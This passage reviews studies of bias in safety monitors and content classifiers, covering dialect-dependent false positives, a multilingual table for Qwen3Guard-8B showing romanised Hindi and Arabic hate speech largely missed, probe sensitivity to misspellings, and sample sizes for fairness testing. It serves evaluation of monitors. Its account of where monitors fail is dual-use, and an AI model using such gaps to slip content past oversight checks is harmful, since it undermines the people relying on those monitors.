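Most measurements of such differences concern text classifiers and dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The study's annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect, so the labels were part of the problem. A probe trained on such labels could learn the same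 bias.

*How AI Fails* (2025) reports a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. Moving the threshold would therefore not remove the difference.

The size and direction of the effect depend on the monitor. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same prompts in standard English. Another was slightly worse at catching harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English.

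A monitor can also have a low false-positive rate because it doesn't understand the text. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. The hateful statements in their test contained no slurs or swear words, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting it to object to it. The Hindi was written in Latin letters, which is common in practice but missing from many safety tests. The table gives results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a language model trained as a text classifier. The last column shows, on a comparable scale, how well individual native speakers separated the same hateful and harmless statements.

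| Language | Harmless statements flagged (%) | Hateful statements missed (%) | AUROC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Hindi speakers are the best treated of the eleven groups if only false alarms are counted, but the classifier barely does better than guessing on their language. The false-alarm rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary messages because the harmless statements were chosen to be difficult. In addition, Qwen3Guard is designed to judge requests to a language model, not hate speech.

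There is less evidence about probes. David and colleagues measured higher scores on benign messages when they were misspelled, which suggests that people who make typing errors would face more false alarms. The increase varied widely, and for one benign message in twenty, the last-token probe's score rose by at least 0.185. The corresponding figure was at most 0.014 for the designs that read the whole message, so reading more positions may spare these users some false alarms as well as catching more harmful requests.

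Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron, when each set was left out of its training data. The emails differ from the instructions in much more than spelling, so the gap shows only that the false alarm rate varies greatly with the kind of writing. None of these studies measured false alarms on English written as a second language.

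Measuring differences in error rate between groups takes many test messages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and each supplies 100 messages, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by an average of 9.2 points by chance alone. With about 200 messages per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others'.

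Testing a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate takes more than 200 harmless messages per group. The monitor would wrongly flag about two of the 200, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 3.6% for the true rate. A test of that size could easily miss a group whose false-positive rate is three times everyone else's.
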